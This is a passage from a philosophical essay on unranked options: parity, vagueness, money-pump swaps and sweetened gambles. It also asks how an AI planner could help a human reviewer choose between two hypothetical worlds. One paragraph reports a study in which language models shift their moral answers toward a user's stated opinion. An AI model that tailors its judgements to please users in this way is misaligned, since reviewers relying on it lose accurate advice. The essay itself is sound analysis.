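In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) offered people "exactly the same" and "I don't know" as separate answers. In the main experiment, 639 people compared gambles whose payouts depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. To encourage honest answers, the experimenters told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers, ignoring any "I don't know" answers, and might later use those tastes to pick a gamble for them.

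About 39% of participants answered "I don't know" at least once, but that answer accounted for only about 3% of all comparisons. When asked why, 75% of these participants said they were unaware of which gamble they liked more, while 17% said they had no way of comparing the two. The first reason suggests ignorance and the second incomparability, but participants may not have worded their reasons that carefully, since someone with no preference could also say they do not know which gamble they prefer.

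Nielsen and Rigotti then looked for the source of the uncertainty. Of the people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% answered "I don't know" at least once. But so did 36% of those who were sure, and about the same share did when the experimenters stated the odds. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were mainly unsure how much risk they wanted to take, so information about the odds would not help them. Similarly, a reviewer with a perfect forecast of both worlds could still be unable to rank them if they have no view on how much autonomy matters. In a version with more complex and ambiguous gambles, 76% answered "I don't know" at least once.

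"Neither" can also mean indifference. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose as many pairs of gift cards as they liked from each of 50 menus, with rewards that discouraged them from including anything they thought worse. About 100 chose fairly consistently, and 83% of these were indifferent between at least two of the pairs. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2026) combines this kind of multiple choice with an option to avoid or delay choosing, to separate indifference from indecision in a single experiment.

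### Hesitation when there is a right answer

People can hesitate in much the same way when a correct answer exists. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) measured how unsure people were about which decision was best for them. The more unsure people were, the less their decisions responded to changes in the odds, so on average their answers were closer to the middle of the range.

*Behavioral attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues 2026) extends this to a wide range of economic decisions, including valuations, forecasts and strategic games. In 93% of the 30 experiments, people responded less to relevant changes when they were less sure of their best decision. Enke and colleagues report that in the problems with objectively correct solutions, people always responded too little.

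A person who ignores a small improvement may therefore be doing what people generally do when they are unsure, even if one option is better. So a muted response to an improvement is poor evidence against a hidden ranking, though this does not show that every unranked pair is a case of ignorance.

### Asking again later

A reviewer with a stable preference should give the same answer when comparing the same plans twice. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often choose differently when they face the same risky decision repeatedly. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, all participants compared the same gambles both with and without the option of not choosing. When forced to choose, about 95% reversed at least one preference they had stated when they were free not to choose. Reversals were most common on the questions that other participants answered with "I don't know". Reversals may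 therefore show which comparisons are difficult, even when the person making them feels sure.

Answers that become steadier over time are harder to interpret. In Costa-Gomes and colleagues' experiments, people who had to choose learned nothing new about the headsets as they went on, yet their odds of making an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each menu. They may have been discovering what they already preferred, or making up their minds for the first time. Similarly, if a reviewer favours the Linked World every time after the first month, the record of answers won't show whether the reviewer found out that it is better or committed to ending loneliness, as Chang's theory allows.

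### From headsets to worlds

People who choose between drinks or headsets have usually tried many similar things, so their hesitation is probably not due to a lack of experience. The reviewer has never experienced anything like the Linked World. Ignorance is therefore more likely to explain the reviewer's hesitation than that of most participants, and a low rate of "I don't know" answers about familiar goods is weak evidence of how often reviewers of unprecedented plans would give that answer.

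The experiments also measure what people prefer or say, not which option is better. Messerli and Reuter asked participants to imagine facing the choice themselves, to learn which option they preferred rather than which preferences they thought permissible. A reviewer who preferred the Linked World in every test would have given good evidence about their own attitude, but someone who thinks the worlds are on a par could accept that evidence and still deny that the Linked World is better.

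## Series of choices and gambles between unranked options

A reviewer who cannot rank two worlds may approve one now and the other when the plans come up again. Each decision can look reasonable on its own, but the two decisions together can leave everyone worse off than if the reviewer had changed nothing.

Suppose the reviewer has approved the Separate World, which scores 8 for autonomy and 4 for connection. The planner offers to switch to the Linked World, which scores 4 and 9. Neither world seems better to the reviewer, who agrees to switch. Later the planner offers a way back, but preparing for the Linked World has used up resources, so only a poorer Separate World is still available, with scores of 7.5 and 3.5. Its total is 3.5 + 4*w*, which is higher than the Linked World's 9 − 5*w* when *w* is above about 0.611. Any weight from 0.4 to 0.7 is still reasonable, so the reviewer cannot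 rank this pair either, and agrees to switch back.

The poorer Separate World is worse than the original in both respects, and its total is half a point lower at every weight.

| Weight on autonomy (*w*) | Change from moving to Linked | Change from moving back | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | +1.40 | −1.90 | −0.50 |
| 0.50 | +0.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.58 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 0.65 | −0.85 | +0.35 | −0.50 |
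| 0.70 | −1.30 | +0.80 | −0.50 |

The losses can grow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who moves back and forth between slightly worse legal careers and slightly worse musical ones, then pays a small fee to return to the career they started with. They have lost money and face the same choice again. If the planner takes half a point off both scores each time a world reappears, six swaps bring the reviewer to a Separate World at 6.5 and 2.5. That world is worse than both original worlds at every weight from 0.4 to 0.7, although that range did not rule out any of the six swaps.

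### A mistake somewhere

If "important" is vague, moving to the Linked World was a mistake on every sharpening that gives autonomy a weight above 5/9 (about 0.556), and moving back was a mistake on every sharpening that gives it a weight below 0.611. Every sharpening meets at least one of these conditions, and those with weights between 0.556 and 0.611 meet both. So the reviewer definitely made at least one mistake, though it may be unsettled which move was mistaken.

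Broome gives the same diagnosis of a choice faced by a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France. The student could stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French Forces. Broome spreads the choice over two days. On the first day, the student can travel by a reasonably safe route, but he decides to stay. By the next day that route has closed, and he decides to leave by a more dangerous one. If he could have chosen among all three options at once, he definitely ought not to have chosen the dangerous journey.

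The safe journey is better than the dangerous one on every sharpening of "better". If it is also better than staying, the student was wrong to stay on the first day. If it is not, staying is better than the dangerous journey, and he was wrong to leave on the second day. Either way, one of his decisions was impermissible, but normally we cannot say which.

Broome thinks vagueness explains the error better than any rival account, partly because it lets an option be more or less permissible. The student should be more reluctant to leave on the second day than on the first, because leaving is a worse option by then. In the running example, moving to the Linked World is a mistake at 48% of the weights, and moving back is a mistake at 70%. If staying and leaving were on a par or incomparable on both days, each decision would be definitely permissible, and Broome sees no good way to explain the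 student's error.

In Rabinowicz's model of parity, no permissible order of preference ranks both the Linked World above the original Separate World and the poorer Separate World above the Linked World. A reviewer who held both preferences at once, and also preferred the original Separate World to the poorer one, would have cyclic preferences, which Rabinowicz counts as impermissible. Broome asks why they are impermissible. A common answer is that people with cyclic preferences will accept a series of swaps that leaves them worse off, but the question was whether accepting such a series is wrong. Rabinowicz also suggests that preferring one thing to another means favouring it more strongly, which makes cycles impossible at any one time. In that case the student must have changed his preferences overnight, and Broome thinks people can rationally do that if they reconsider.

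Broome thinks that, on the vagueness view, a student who stayed on the first day may still leave on the second, even though leaving guarantees that he will have done something wrong. According to Broome, Elson has argued in unpublished work that the view implies the student ought not to leave. Broome replies with a variant in which both journeys are definitely better than staying. A student who wrongly stayed on the first day should then correct the mistake by leaving on the second, even though the better route has gone. In the original case, Broome thinks the student may regret having stayed and may decide to leave, with most of the error lying in the earlier decision.

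If the reviewer is merely ignorant of the correct weight, at least one of the two swaps was also a mistake, but both may have been reasonable at the time. Suppose the reviewer at first thinks all weights from 0.4 to 0.7 are equally likely. The expected totals are 6.2 for the original Separate World, 6.25 for the Linked World and 5.7 for the poorer Separate World, so the reviewer should accept the Linked World and refuse to swap it for the poorer Separate World. If they then learn that the correct weight is at least 0.65, the Linked World's expected total falls to about 5.6 and the poorer Separate World's rises to 6.2. They should now make the second swap, and they end up half a point worse off than if they had known this earlier and kept the original Separate World.

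### Sticking to a choice

If the worlds are on a par or incomparable, protection against such losses must come from something other than their ranking. Maximalism permits both swaps, because at each step the new world is not worse than the current one. Comparativism also permits both if the worlds are on a par. If they are incomparable, a comparativist can justify neither swapping nor keeping the current world.

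The reviewer's own plan may offer some protection. Intentions tend to last, so a student who decides to look after his mother will normally still intend to do so the next morning. Broome adds that it is irrational to drop an intention without thinking about it. But he concedes that this protection is weak, because the student may think again and change his mind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Broome's earlier suggestion that choosing law over music also means deciding against any less attractive musical career. Someone who later takes a poorer job in music has to repudiate the earlier choice, but they may do so and end up worse off without being irrational. Their position would be puzzling only if they endorsed both decisions at the same time.

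The entry also describes Nien-hê Hsieh's response that a career is usually successful only if a person stays with it, and that constant switching is close to having no career at all. This applies well to the two worlds, because people who kept moving between them would have neither settled private lives nor lasting bonds, and the scores of 8 and 9 would no longer describe what they got. Hsieh's point has less force against a single switch and return, which would leave time for either way of life to develop.

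A reviewer could also adopt a rule never to accept a world that is worse than one they have already given up. This would exclude the poorer Separate World, but the rule is too strict. Suppose the reviewer had carelessly given up a Separate World at 10 and 7, which beats the Linked World at every weight from 0.4 to 0.7. If they were then offered a version at 9.5 and 6.5, it would still beat the Linked World at every weight in that range, but the rule would forbid them to accept it. This is Broome's case of the mistaken student again. The rule needs an exception for worlds that are clearly better than the current one. With that exception, the rule also lets the reviewer go back after learning that the correct weight is at least 0.65, and stops them only while they cannot rank the two options.

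Commitment, in Chang's sense, can have a similar effect. In a chapter of the volume edited by Andersson and Herlitz, Chang describes someone who chooses interior design over investment banking and commits to the autonomy it offers. That person may then have more reason to choose design than banking, with or without a year-end bonus, so a later choice between design and banking without the bonus is no longer hard. Broome accepts that this could work but calls it a partial solution, because commitments may still leave some options unranked and people may drift instead of committing.

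### The freedom to end up worse off

Chang does not think people always need protection. Suppose the person who chose interior design did not commit to it, and later switches to banking without the bonus, when they could have had banking with the bonus. Chang calls this kind of loss "normative leakage" and argues that it is rationally permissible in hard choices. It would be a mistake if vagueness explained hard choices, so Chang concludes that vagueness does not explain them.

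The argument begins with an imaginary place called Easy World, whose inhabitants can always tell, without error, whether one option is better than another or the two are equal. They know which career to follow, whom to marry and how many children to have, and when two options are equal they know that they may toss a coin. Chang thinks something would be missing from their lives, because reasons would determine every aspect of life and people would have nothing to do but find out what those reasons required. The same would be true in Challenging World, Chang's variant in which finding out takes hard work, because people would still only be discovering answers that already existed.

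According to Chang, hard choices in our world let people determine the direction of their own lives where reasons don't settle what to do. This includes the freedom to try one thing and then turn to another, even if they lose something by switching. Chang writes that "the freedom to leak normativity is what hard cases are for." This freedom exists only when the options really are on a par, and Chang says that too much leakage would undermine rational agency.

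Easy World helps explain why we might want this freedom, but it does not show that we have it. People could also determine the direction of their lives by choosing freely once and then following the rule against accepting something worse than what they gave up. Chang also needs the claim that someone who changes course at a loss need not have made any mistake. This is plausible for many people who change careers, but they have usually learned something from the job they are leaving. They may have had to take the loss to learn it, which the ignorance view can explain just as well. A clearer test would be a person who took the worse career without having learned anything or changed in any way, and it is harder to believe that this person made no mistake.

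Broome can also accept much of what Chang says, since he does not think the second choice is definitely wrong and allows that most of the error may lie in the first. Chang replies that this still implies an error somewhere, when there need not have been one.

Chang's limit is also weaker than it sounds, because requiring the options to be on a par restricts each swap but not the total loss. In the series of six swaps, the two worlds could be on a par every time, yet the reviewer ended up with a world worse than both of those they started with. A reviewer would impose that loss on everyone who has to live in the resulting world, whereas someone who makes such a series of choices about their own career bears the loss themselves.

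### Take the sugar

Unranked options also cause problems when the chooser does not know which one a decision will bring about. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) considers people whose lack of preference between two items is "insensitive to mild sweetening", as in the small improvement argument.

Suppose a fair coin will decide which world people get, and the reviewer can choose between two gambles. The improved Separate World scores 8.5 and 4, and the improved Linked World scores 4 and 9.5.

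| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | Separate | Linked |
| Sweetened gamble | Improved Linked | Improved Separate |

Each gamble gives an even chance of a Separate World and a Linked World, but the sweetened gamble gives a better version of each. Hare thinks we should take the sweetened gamble. But nothing seems to favour it when we look at each side of the coin separately. If the coin lands heads, the reviewer gets the improved Linked World instead of the original Separate World. If it lands tails, they get the improved Separate World instead of the original Linked World. Neither improved world is better than the one it replaces, so the reviewer knows before the toss that the sweetened gamble will not produce a better world than the plain one would have.

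In another chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Rabinowicz defends the sweetened gamble by adding a third gamble, which reverses the plain one by giving the original Linked World on heads and the original Separate World on tails. The coin is fair and nobody cares how it lands, so the plain and reversed gambles are equally good. Whichever way the coin lands, the sweetened gamble gives an improved version of the world that the reversed gamble gives. It is therefore better than the reversed gamble, and so must also be better than the plain one.

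Rabinowicz also explains why the argument from each side of the coin is unreliable. Suppose you can bet a dollar on heads or a dollar on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet wins and the other loses, so their results are never equally good. But before the toss, the bets are equally good. So a relation that holds between the results on both sides of the coin may not hold between the gambles.

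### Schoenfield's case against the sugar

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, argues that nobody is required to take the sweetened gamble if the prizes are on a par. Suppose you want to give a large sum to charity, and could either pay for 50 extra meals a day for homeless people or start an arts programme at a school in a poor area, which you know are on a par. You have to deliver the money in cash to one of two offices in the countryside, one for each project. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but you have forgotten which is which and have no phone signal. You see a man carrying a heavy suitcase eastwards on a hot day, and you can give him a lift if you drive east.

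Helping him makes either donation slightly better, and you think each charity is equally likely to be in the east, so driving east has a higher expected value however you assign numbers to the outcomes. Schoenfield still thinks you may drive west, because you know that wherever the charities are, going east will not lead to a better result than going west. The benefit of the lift is too small to make a donation to one charity better than a donation to the other.

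Schoenfield bases this on a principle called LINK, which applies when only value matters. If you are certain that one option will bring about more value than the other, LINK requires you to choose it. If you are certain that neither will bring about more value than the other, you may choose either. The argument for LINK is that we calculate expected value only because we care about actual value. If you knew that spinach would make you no healthier than kale, a doctor who cared only about your health would have no reason to insist on spinach. Schoenfield says that a theory that requires you to drive east has "an expected-value fetish".

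Schoenfield presents Hare as replying that every reason to go west is also a reason to go east, and that the traveller gives you one more reason to go east. Schoenfield answers that this depends on how we describe the reasons. The chance to help one of the two charities is a reason to go in either direction, but the chance to help whichever charity is in the west is a reason only to go west.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, agree that we should ultimately care about outcomes, but deny that only their overall ranking matters, and accuse those who think so of "an overall-ranking fetish". In their example, a coin decides whether you become a lawyer or a poet. Law pays more and poetry is more fulfilling. A second, sweetened gamble swaps which side of the coin leads to which career and adds a dollar to both salaries. The two gambles offer the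 same prospect of fulfilment, but the sweetened one offers a slightly better prospect of money. This gives you a reason to take it that comes entirely from features of the outcomes.

They also support the step in which Rabinowicz reverses the coin, though someone who accepts LINK would probably reject that step. A dreadful world that is worse than both the Separate World and the Linked World in every respect is easy for anyone to rank below them, so it should not matter which of two equally likely events produces the dreadful world and which produces, say, the Separate World. The next example has four gambles, each with three equally likely results.

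| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Separate | Linked | Dreadful |
| B | Dreadful | Linked | Separate |
| C | Linked | Dreadful | Separate |
| D | Linked | Separate | Dreadful |

Each row differs from the one above it only in that the dreadful world has swapped places with another world. The reviewer should therefore be indifferent between each row and the next, and so between A and D. A and D differ only in that the Separate World and the Linked World have swapped places, so it should not matter which side of a fair coin produces which of those two worlds.

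This argument assumes that indifference carries over from one pair to the next, and that an event with the same result in both gambles can be ignored when comparing them. Some decision theorists reject the second assumption, known as the sure-thing principle. But LINK allows a reviewer to refuse the sweetened gamble only if one of these assumptions fails, or if it can matter which event produces a dreadful world. The case for taking the sweetened gamble is therefore stronger than the case for being free to refuse it.

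If Francis and Gustafsson are right, the sweetened gamble is better even if the two worlds are incomparable, because nothing in the table requires us to compare them with each other. A comparativist could then justify choosing the sweetened gamble without being able to justify choosing either world directly. Francis and Gustafsson also reject Tarsney and colleagues' principle that one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than one of the other's. Suppose you can have a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, or a gamble with equal chances of $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so you might sensibly prefer the first job to the gamble even if you can't rank it against either of the gamble's outcomes.

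If it is vague which world is better, the sweetened gamble still has a higher expected total on every sharpening, at 6.75 − 0.5*w* compared with 6.5 − 0.5*w* for the plain gamble. At a weight of 0.4, for example, the sweetened gamble does 1.7 points better than the plain one if the coin lands heads and 1.2 points worse if it lands tails. Schoenfield finds it odd that you could definitely be required to choose one option while knowing that neither is definitely better. But an option that is not definitely better may still be better, and on every sharpening the sweetened gamble either gains more on one side of the coin than it loses on the other, or gains on both.

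The same figures apply if one weight is correct and the reviewer does not know which. In that case Schoenfield agrees that they should take the sweetened gamble, and would say the same of anyone who has not ruled out that one prize is better or that the two are equally good. On Schoenfield's view, only people who know that the prizes are on a par may refuse. A reviewer comparing two unprecedented worlds is unlikely to know this, so even Schoenfield's view implies that they should probably take the gamble.

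## What a better-informed AI could resolve

A reviewer who cannot rank the Separate World and the Linked World could ask the planner, which may know far more than any human. How much the answer helps depends on why the reviewer cannot rank them.

### Facts and experience

A better-informed AI can most clearly help when the reviewer lacks facts. In the earlier example about friendship in the Linked World, a certain answer was worth 10 points, and a trial that was right 80% of the time was worth 5. Suppose the planner's forecasts are right 95% of the time. After a favourable forecast, the Linked World's expected score rises to 87.5. After an unfavourable one, the reviewer keeps the Separate World, which scores 70. The average is 78.75, so the forecast adds 8.75 points to the Separate World's 70. It also doesn't require anyone to spend years in a trial community.

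The reviewer gets this benefit only if they have reason to trust the forecast. If they can justify assuming only that the planner is right 60% of the time, the forecast is worth nothing, just as a trial with that accuracy was. The planner could build a record by predicting things that people can soon check, such as how the residents of a new town will fare. But success with new towns is weaker evidence that the planner can predict life in a society where everyone shares memories.

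Missing experience is harder to supply. If Paul is right, no description can teach the reviewer what sharing memories is like, but a simulation might teach them part of it. In an afternoon they could learn how it feels to receive a stranger's memory, but not how it feels to be known completely for decades or to slowly lose track of which ideas were their own.

The planner could instead predict how residents would rate their lives, which is all that Pettigrew's method requires. On the earlier figures, the Linked World has the higher expected score if more than 60% of people would take to it. A reliable forecast of "at least 75%" would therefore be enough, and the reviewer would not need to experience that life or know the exact percentage. The forecast would not settle how much the residents' approval should count if living there had changed what they valued, as in the vampire example.

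### A report of the correct weight

Suppose now that one weight on autonomy is correct and the planner reports that it is 0.6. The Separate World then scores 6.4 and the Linked World 6.0. At 0.5, the Linked World would score higher, by 6.5 to 6.0. A small error in the weight would therefore reverse the recommendation, so the reviewer needs some way to check the weight the planner reports.

One way to check the weight is to work out what it implies for easier choices. A weight of 0.6 makes a point of autonomy worth 1.5 points of connection. If the planner had reported 0.95, a point of autonomy would be worth 19 points of connection. That is more than the whole scale, so the reviewer could confidently reject it. But the reviewer had already ruled out weights below 0.4 and above 0.7 by thinking carefully, and couldn't narrow the range further. The reviewer can therefore use this check to catch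 a large error, but not to decide between 0.5 and 0.6.

The reviewer could also ask the same question in different ways. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured how much users can shift language models' answers to moral questions. Stating an opposing opinion moved the answers by 12 to 13 percentage points on average, while insults and bare expressions of doubt moved them by only 1.8 to 2.9. So the reviewer should first ask for the weight without revealing which world they favour, then ask again while pretending to favour each. If the weight changes, the planner has probably not discovered a moral fact, but even a planner that gives the same weight every time may be consistently wrong. Agreement among several AI systems is also weak evidence if they learned from much the same text.

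The planner's arguments may be more useful than its figure. It might point out something the reviewer had overlooked, such as that people who have never made a decision alone are badly placed to judge what they have lost. If the reviewer rejected every weight below 0.57 because of such arguments, they could see for themselves that the Separate World was better, without taking the planner's figure on trust. They would still have to guard against arguments that were merely persuasive.

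### Listing the sharpenings

If "important" is vague, there is no correct weight for the planner to report, but it can show which conclusions do not depend on the choice of weight. Suppose it lists seven weights, from 0.4 to 0.7 in steps of 0.05, and two readings of "friend", one that allows linked residents to be friends and one that does not. Together these make 14 sharpenings. The improved Separate World beats the original on all of them, so the reviewer can rely on that ranking.

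The original Separate World beats the Linked World on 10 of the 14 combinations. It wins at all seven weights if linked residents cannot be friends, because the Linked World's connection score then falls to 5, and at three weights if they can. This proportion depends as much on the planner's list as on the worlds, so it doesn't show that the Separate World is probably better. If the planner had listed the weights in steps of 0.1, the count would have been 6 out of 8, and adding readings of other words could change the proportion again.

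Epistemicists think that one sharpening is correct but that people could pick it only by luck. Williamson's explanation is that the boundary shifts with usage and people's answers would not shift with it. A more intelligent mind might do better if its answers would shift too, but it would need a complete record of how people use the word and the exact rule by which usage fixes meaning. Nobody has such a rule, and we could not test a proposed one on borderline cases because we do not know the answers there. Schoenfield's anthropologist raises a further doubt, because even a perfect calculation from usage does not seem like a way to settle a moral question.

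### When there is no ranking to find

If the two worlds are incomparable or on a par, even a planner that knew everything about them would find that neither was better. It could tell the reviewer so, and the reviewer could stop looking. But the reviewer would find this report as hard to check as the weight of 0.6.

More facts can still help if the descriptions of the worlds are wrong. Suppose the planner discovers that people in the Linked World could keep any memory private, and that this raises its autonomy score from 4 to 6. Its total becomes 9 − 3*w*, which is higher than the Separate World's 4 + 4*w* at every weight below about 0.71, and so throughout the range from 0.4 to 0.7. The worlds as first described may still be on a par, but they were not the worlds the reviewer was choosing between. So even someone convinced that two worlds are on a par has a reason to check the descriptions.

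### What people would want if they knew more

A planner might predict which world people would want if they were better informed, rather than judge which world is better. Some philosophers think a person's good consists in something like these informed wants. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of them, who made no mistakes in reasoning, would want their actual self to want. This idealised self advises the actual one and need not want the same things for itself.

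David Sobel objected in 1994 that such an adviser would have to know many different lives from the inside, and that some lives depend on not knowing about others. His example is an Amish person unaware of what the wider society offers. Similarly, someone who remembers being linked cannot experience the Separate World as a person who has never been linked would. The adviser could perhaps forget each life before starting the next and recall them all at the end, but they probably could not fairly compare memories formed from such different points of view. In 1995 Connie Rosati added that someone who absorbed all this information might change so much that their actual self would have no reason to accept their advice.

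In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. Under "coherent extrapolated volition", an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act on these wishes only where they largely agreed. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't help rank the two worlds if informed people would still disagree about them.

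In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) raises the more basic problem that different ways of idealising a person may lead to different values, with no one way privileged. A reviewer might settle on a weight of 0.45 after spending ten years in a linked community and then studying philosophy, but on 0.65 after doing these in the opposite order. Asking an idealised self which order is right does not help, because the reviewer would first have to choose which idealised self to ask. Carlsmith concludes that people cannot forever aim to approximate an idealised self, and have to create themselves, often in the here and now. This is close to Chang's view of commitment, but does not depend on parity.

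Idealised selves may agree about some things. If every reasonable way of informing people led them to prefer the same world, the reviewer would have a strong reason to approve it. A planner could test this by simulating many idealisations, much as it lists many sharpenings.

### A third world

The planner may help most by designing a new world. Suppose that in this world people live independently and share memories only when, and with whom, they choose, and that it scores 8 for autonomy and 9 for connection. It matches the Separate World in autonomy and the Linked World in connection, and beats each on the other value. It is therefore better than both by the principle that Hedden and Muñoz defend. The reviewer can conclude this without knowing the correct weight, or even whether there is one.

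A less perfect world may be good enough. One that scores 7.5 and 7 has less autonomy than the Separate World and less connection than the Linked World, but its total, 7 + 0.5*w*, is higher than both of theirs at every weight from 0.4 to 0.7. So it is better than both whether one of those weights is correct, "important" is vague between them, or all of them are permissible. Only someone who thinks autonomy and connection cannot be traded off at all would be unable to rank it.

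*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) uses decision theory to study this kind of search. It treats an option as a rough description that covers several more specific acts. "Link people's minds", for example, covers both permanent linking and linking that people can switch off. Distinguishing these acts is called refinement. Before refining, the chooser does not know how good the specific acts are, but must value the rough option at the average they expect to find.

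Their theorem about dilemmas concerns two options, each better than the other on one of two values. The chooser refines one option into two specific acts. If the chooser's uncertainty covers a region of possible results in which one of these acts beats all the alternatives on both values, there is a positive probability that refinement will reveal such an act. If it does, the chooser can take that act without weighing one value against the other.

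This conclusion follows almost directly from the condition that someone gives some probability to finding an act that is better in both respects. The theorem does not determine how large that probability is. The rule about averages also limits how hopeful the reviewer can be. Suppose they see a one-in-four chance that linking will divide into a switchable version with 8.5 for autonomy and a permanent version with 3.5. If they weight the two versions equally, the average is 6. Because the Linked World's current score is 4, the reviewer must expect an average of only about 3.3 in the other three cases out of four.

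London and Mohseni also prove that refining one's best option has a positive expected value if the refining uses up nothing of value, the rule about averages holds, and the specific acts might differ in value. If one way of carrying out a plan is worth 50 and another is worth 80, and the two are equally likely, the unspecified plan is worth 65. A chooser who can tell them apart can take the one worth 80. If each round of refinement uses up a fixed amount of value and brings a smaller gain than the last, the chooser should continue until the expected gain falls below that amount.

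The result assumes that the chooser can decide which specific act happens. If nobody could keep linking switchable once it began, knowing that the switchable version is better would not help.

Sometimes no third option gives people everything they want. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a method for finding such cases in classic literature. A language model extracted 185 candidate dilemmas and wrote each as a set of logical constraints. A program then checked that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both, and 156 dilemmas passed. The result of such a check depends on how the situation is described. If a planner assumes that linking is permanent, that assumption alone may lead it to conclude that no world scores 8 and 9.

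People facing everyday dilemmas often choose an alternative to the two original options when one is offered. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two alternatives to each of 307 dilemmas, a compromise and an option that reframed the problem. People chose one of the alternatives about 60% of the time when humans had written them and 62% when GPT-5 had. For fifteen language models, the figures were 41% and 82%. The human and GPT-5 alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a reviewer who relies on AI critics to assess a third future proposed by a planner should worry that the critics favour proposals written by an AI.

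In direct comparisons, alternatives written by three models generally beat human-written ones, though the most popular were not always the most feasible. Choi and colleagues tested the alternatives only as written proposals, and a compromise can be popular without being better in both respects. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that the third world is possible before comparing it with the other two.

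### Whether an AI would notice

So far the reviewer has recognised the problem and asked the planner for help. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025, revised 2026) argues that current AI agents cannot recognise it themselves. They cannot tell an unranked pair from two equally good options or from a pair in which one option is clearly better. Wang calls this the Identification Problem and traces it to the two main ways such agents pursue several goals at once.

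The first is to add up weighted scores. A self-driving car's planning system typically combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into a single score, using weights that engineers have tuned in tests. Once the weights are fixed, any two options can be ranked or are tied. A planner that used a weight of 0.6 would always recommend the Separate World, and its output would not show that another reasonable weight reverses the result.

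The second is to list the Pareto set, which contains every option for which no alternative is better on one goal and at least as good on the rest. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers. They plotted the rules that could not be improved on one goal, such as reducing deaths, without doing worse on another, such as equal access between regions, and left the choice to policymakers. A Pareto set would include both worlds, but it would also include pairs that are easy to rank. A world that scored 1 for autonomy and 9.1 for connection would be in the same set as the Linked World, which scores 4 and 9, even though it is worse than the Linked World whenever the weight on autonomy is above about 0.03. Options that are exactly equal can also appear together in a Pareto set.

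Wang thinks this causes three problems for alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. The "blockage problem" is that if no single set of weights is right, designers cannot specify the right trade-off between values, even when experts agree and are certain about the values. The "untrustworthiness problem" is that we would distrust someone who never found a choice hard. For example, we would think something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had easily preferred one option. The "unreliability problem" is that an AI trained on people's choices cannot determine whether a person who went to Lisbon instead of Barcelona preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it by thinking it over.

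The second problem seems the weakest. As Wang acknowledges, people have long let ordinary computer programs make decisions without expecting them to find any decision hard. A reviewer has a better reason to distrust a planner for hiding a disputed trade-off inside a single score, whether or not the planner can hesitate.

Wang's proposed remedy builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz's model of permissible orders. An AI would contain several reward models that give slightly different weights to the same goals, and it would prefer one option to another only if every model ranked it higher. Suppose seven models use the weights from 0.4 to 0.7 in steps of 0.05. Four rank the Linked World higher and three rank the Separate World higher. After the small improvement in autonomy, three rank the Linked World higher and four rank the improved Separate World higher. The improvement would reverse a majority vote,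 but a unanimity rule gives no verdict in either case, just as the reviewer reached none.

This would be a real improvement on a single score, though somebody still has to choose the range of weights. With two goals, worlds that have different scores can tie at one weight at most, so the seven models could never all rank two such worlds as equally good. The ensemble also couldn't show why its models ranked worlds differently. Wang distinguishes it from robust optimisation, in which designers assume there is a correct weight and guard against not knowing it. But the difference is only in how designers interpret the weights. The seven models would split four to three whether the weights were all permissible, were sharpenings of a vague word, or were guesses at a single correct value.

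### What language models do with unranked options

This argument applies less clearly to language models, because they can discuss a choice at length and say that it is hard. Wang replies that they only play the role of a decision-maker by predicting text, and that even if we treat them as decision-makers, no study has shown that they can identify unranked options. They could in theory learn to label choices between such options as people do, but the available data rarely distinguish these choices from ties and uncertainty.

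Newer experiments mostly support the claim that models do this badly. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney and let them choose a coin toss instead. The models chose the coin toss far less often than people did. Four smaller models learned to choose it after training on 3,960 human decisions, but more than 60% of their coin-toss answers came in cases where the person had chosen a patient.

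Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models from 2025 a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. For some pairs, the ranking does not determine the answer. The models reported this in at most 20% of those cases and usually chose the bundle with the best single item, even when the other contained more than 20 items.

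The four models did better on another task, which gave them only some of a person's preferences between pairs of items, when they could answer "not enough information to decide". All four then recognised nearly every pair that the stated preferences left open. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began to give that answer for pairs that the preferences did settle, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 100% to 33%. So these models can mark a question as open, but they do not reliably distinguish open questions from settled ones. The test also concerned missing information about someone's preferences, which is closer to ignorance than to incomparability or parity.

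Some models may already contain something like Wang's ensemble. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models choose repeatedly between pairs of items. One model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Random error around a single ranking could not explain the overall pattern, and a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. On moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from one to almost five across models.

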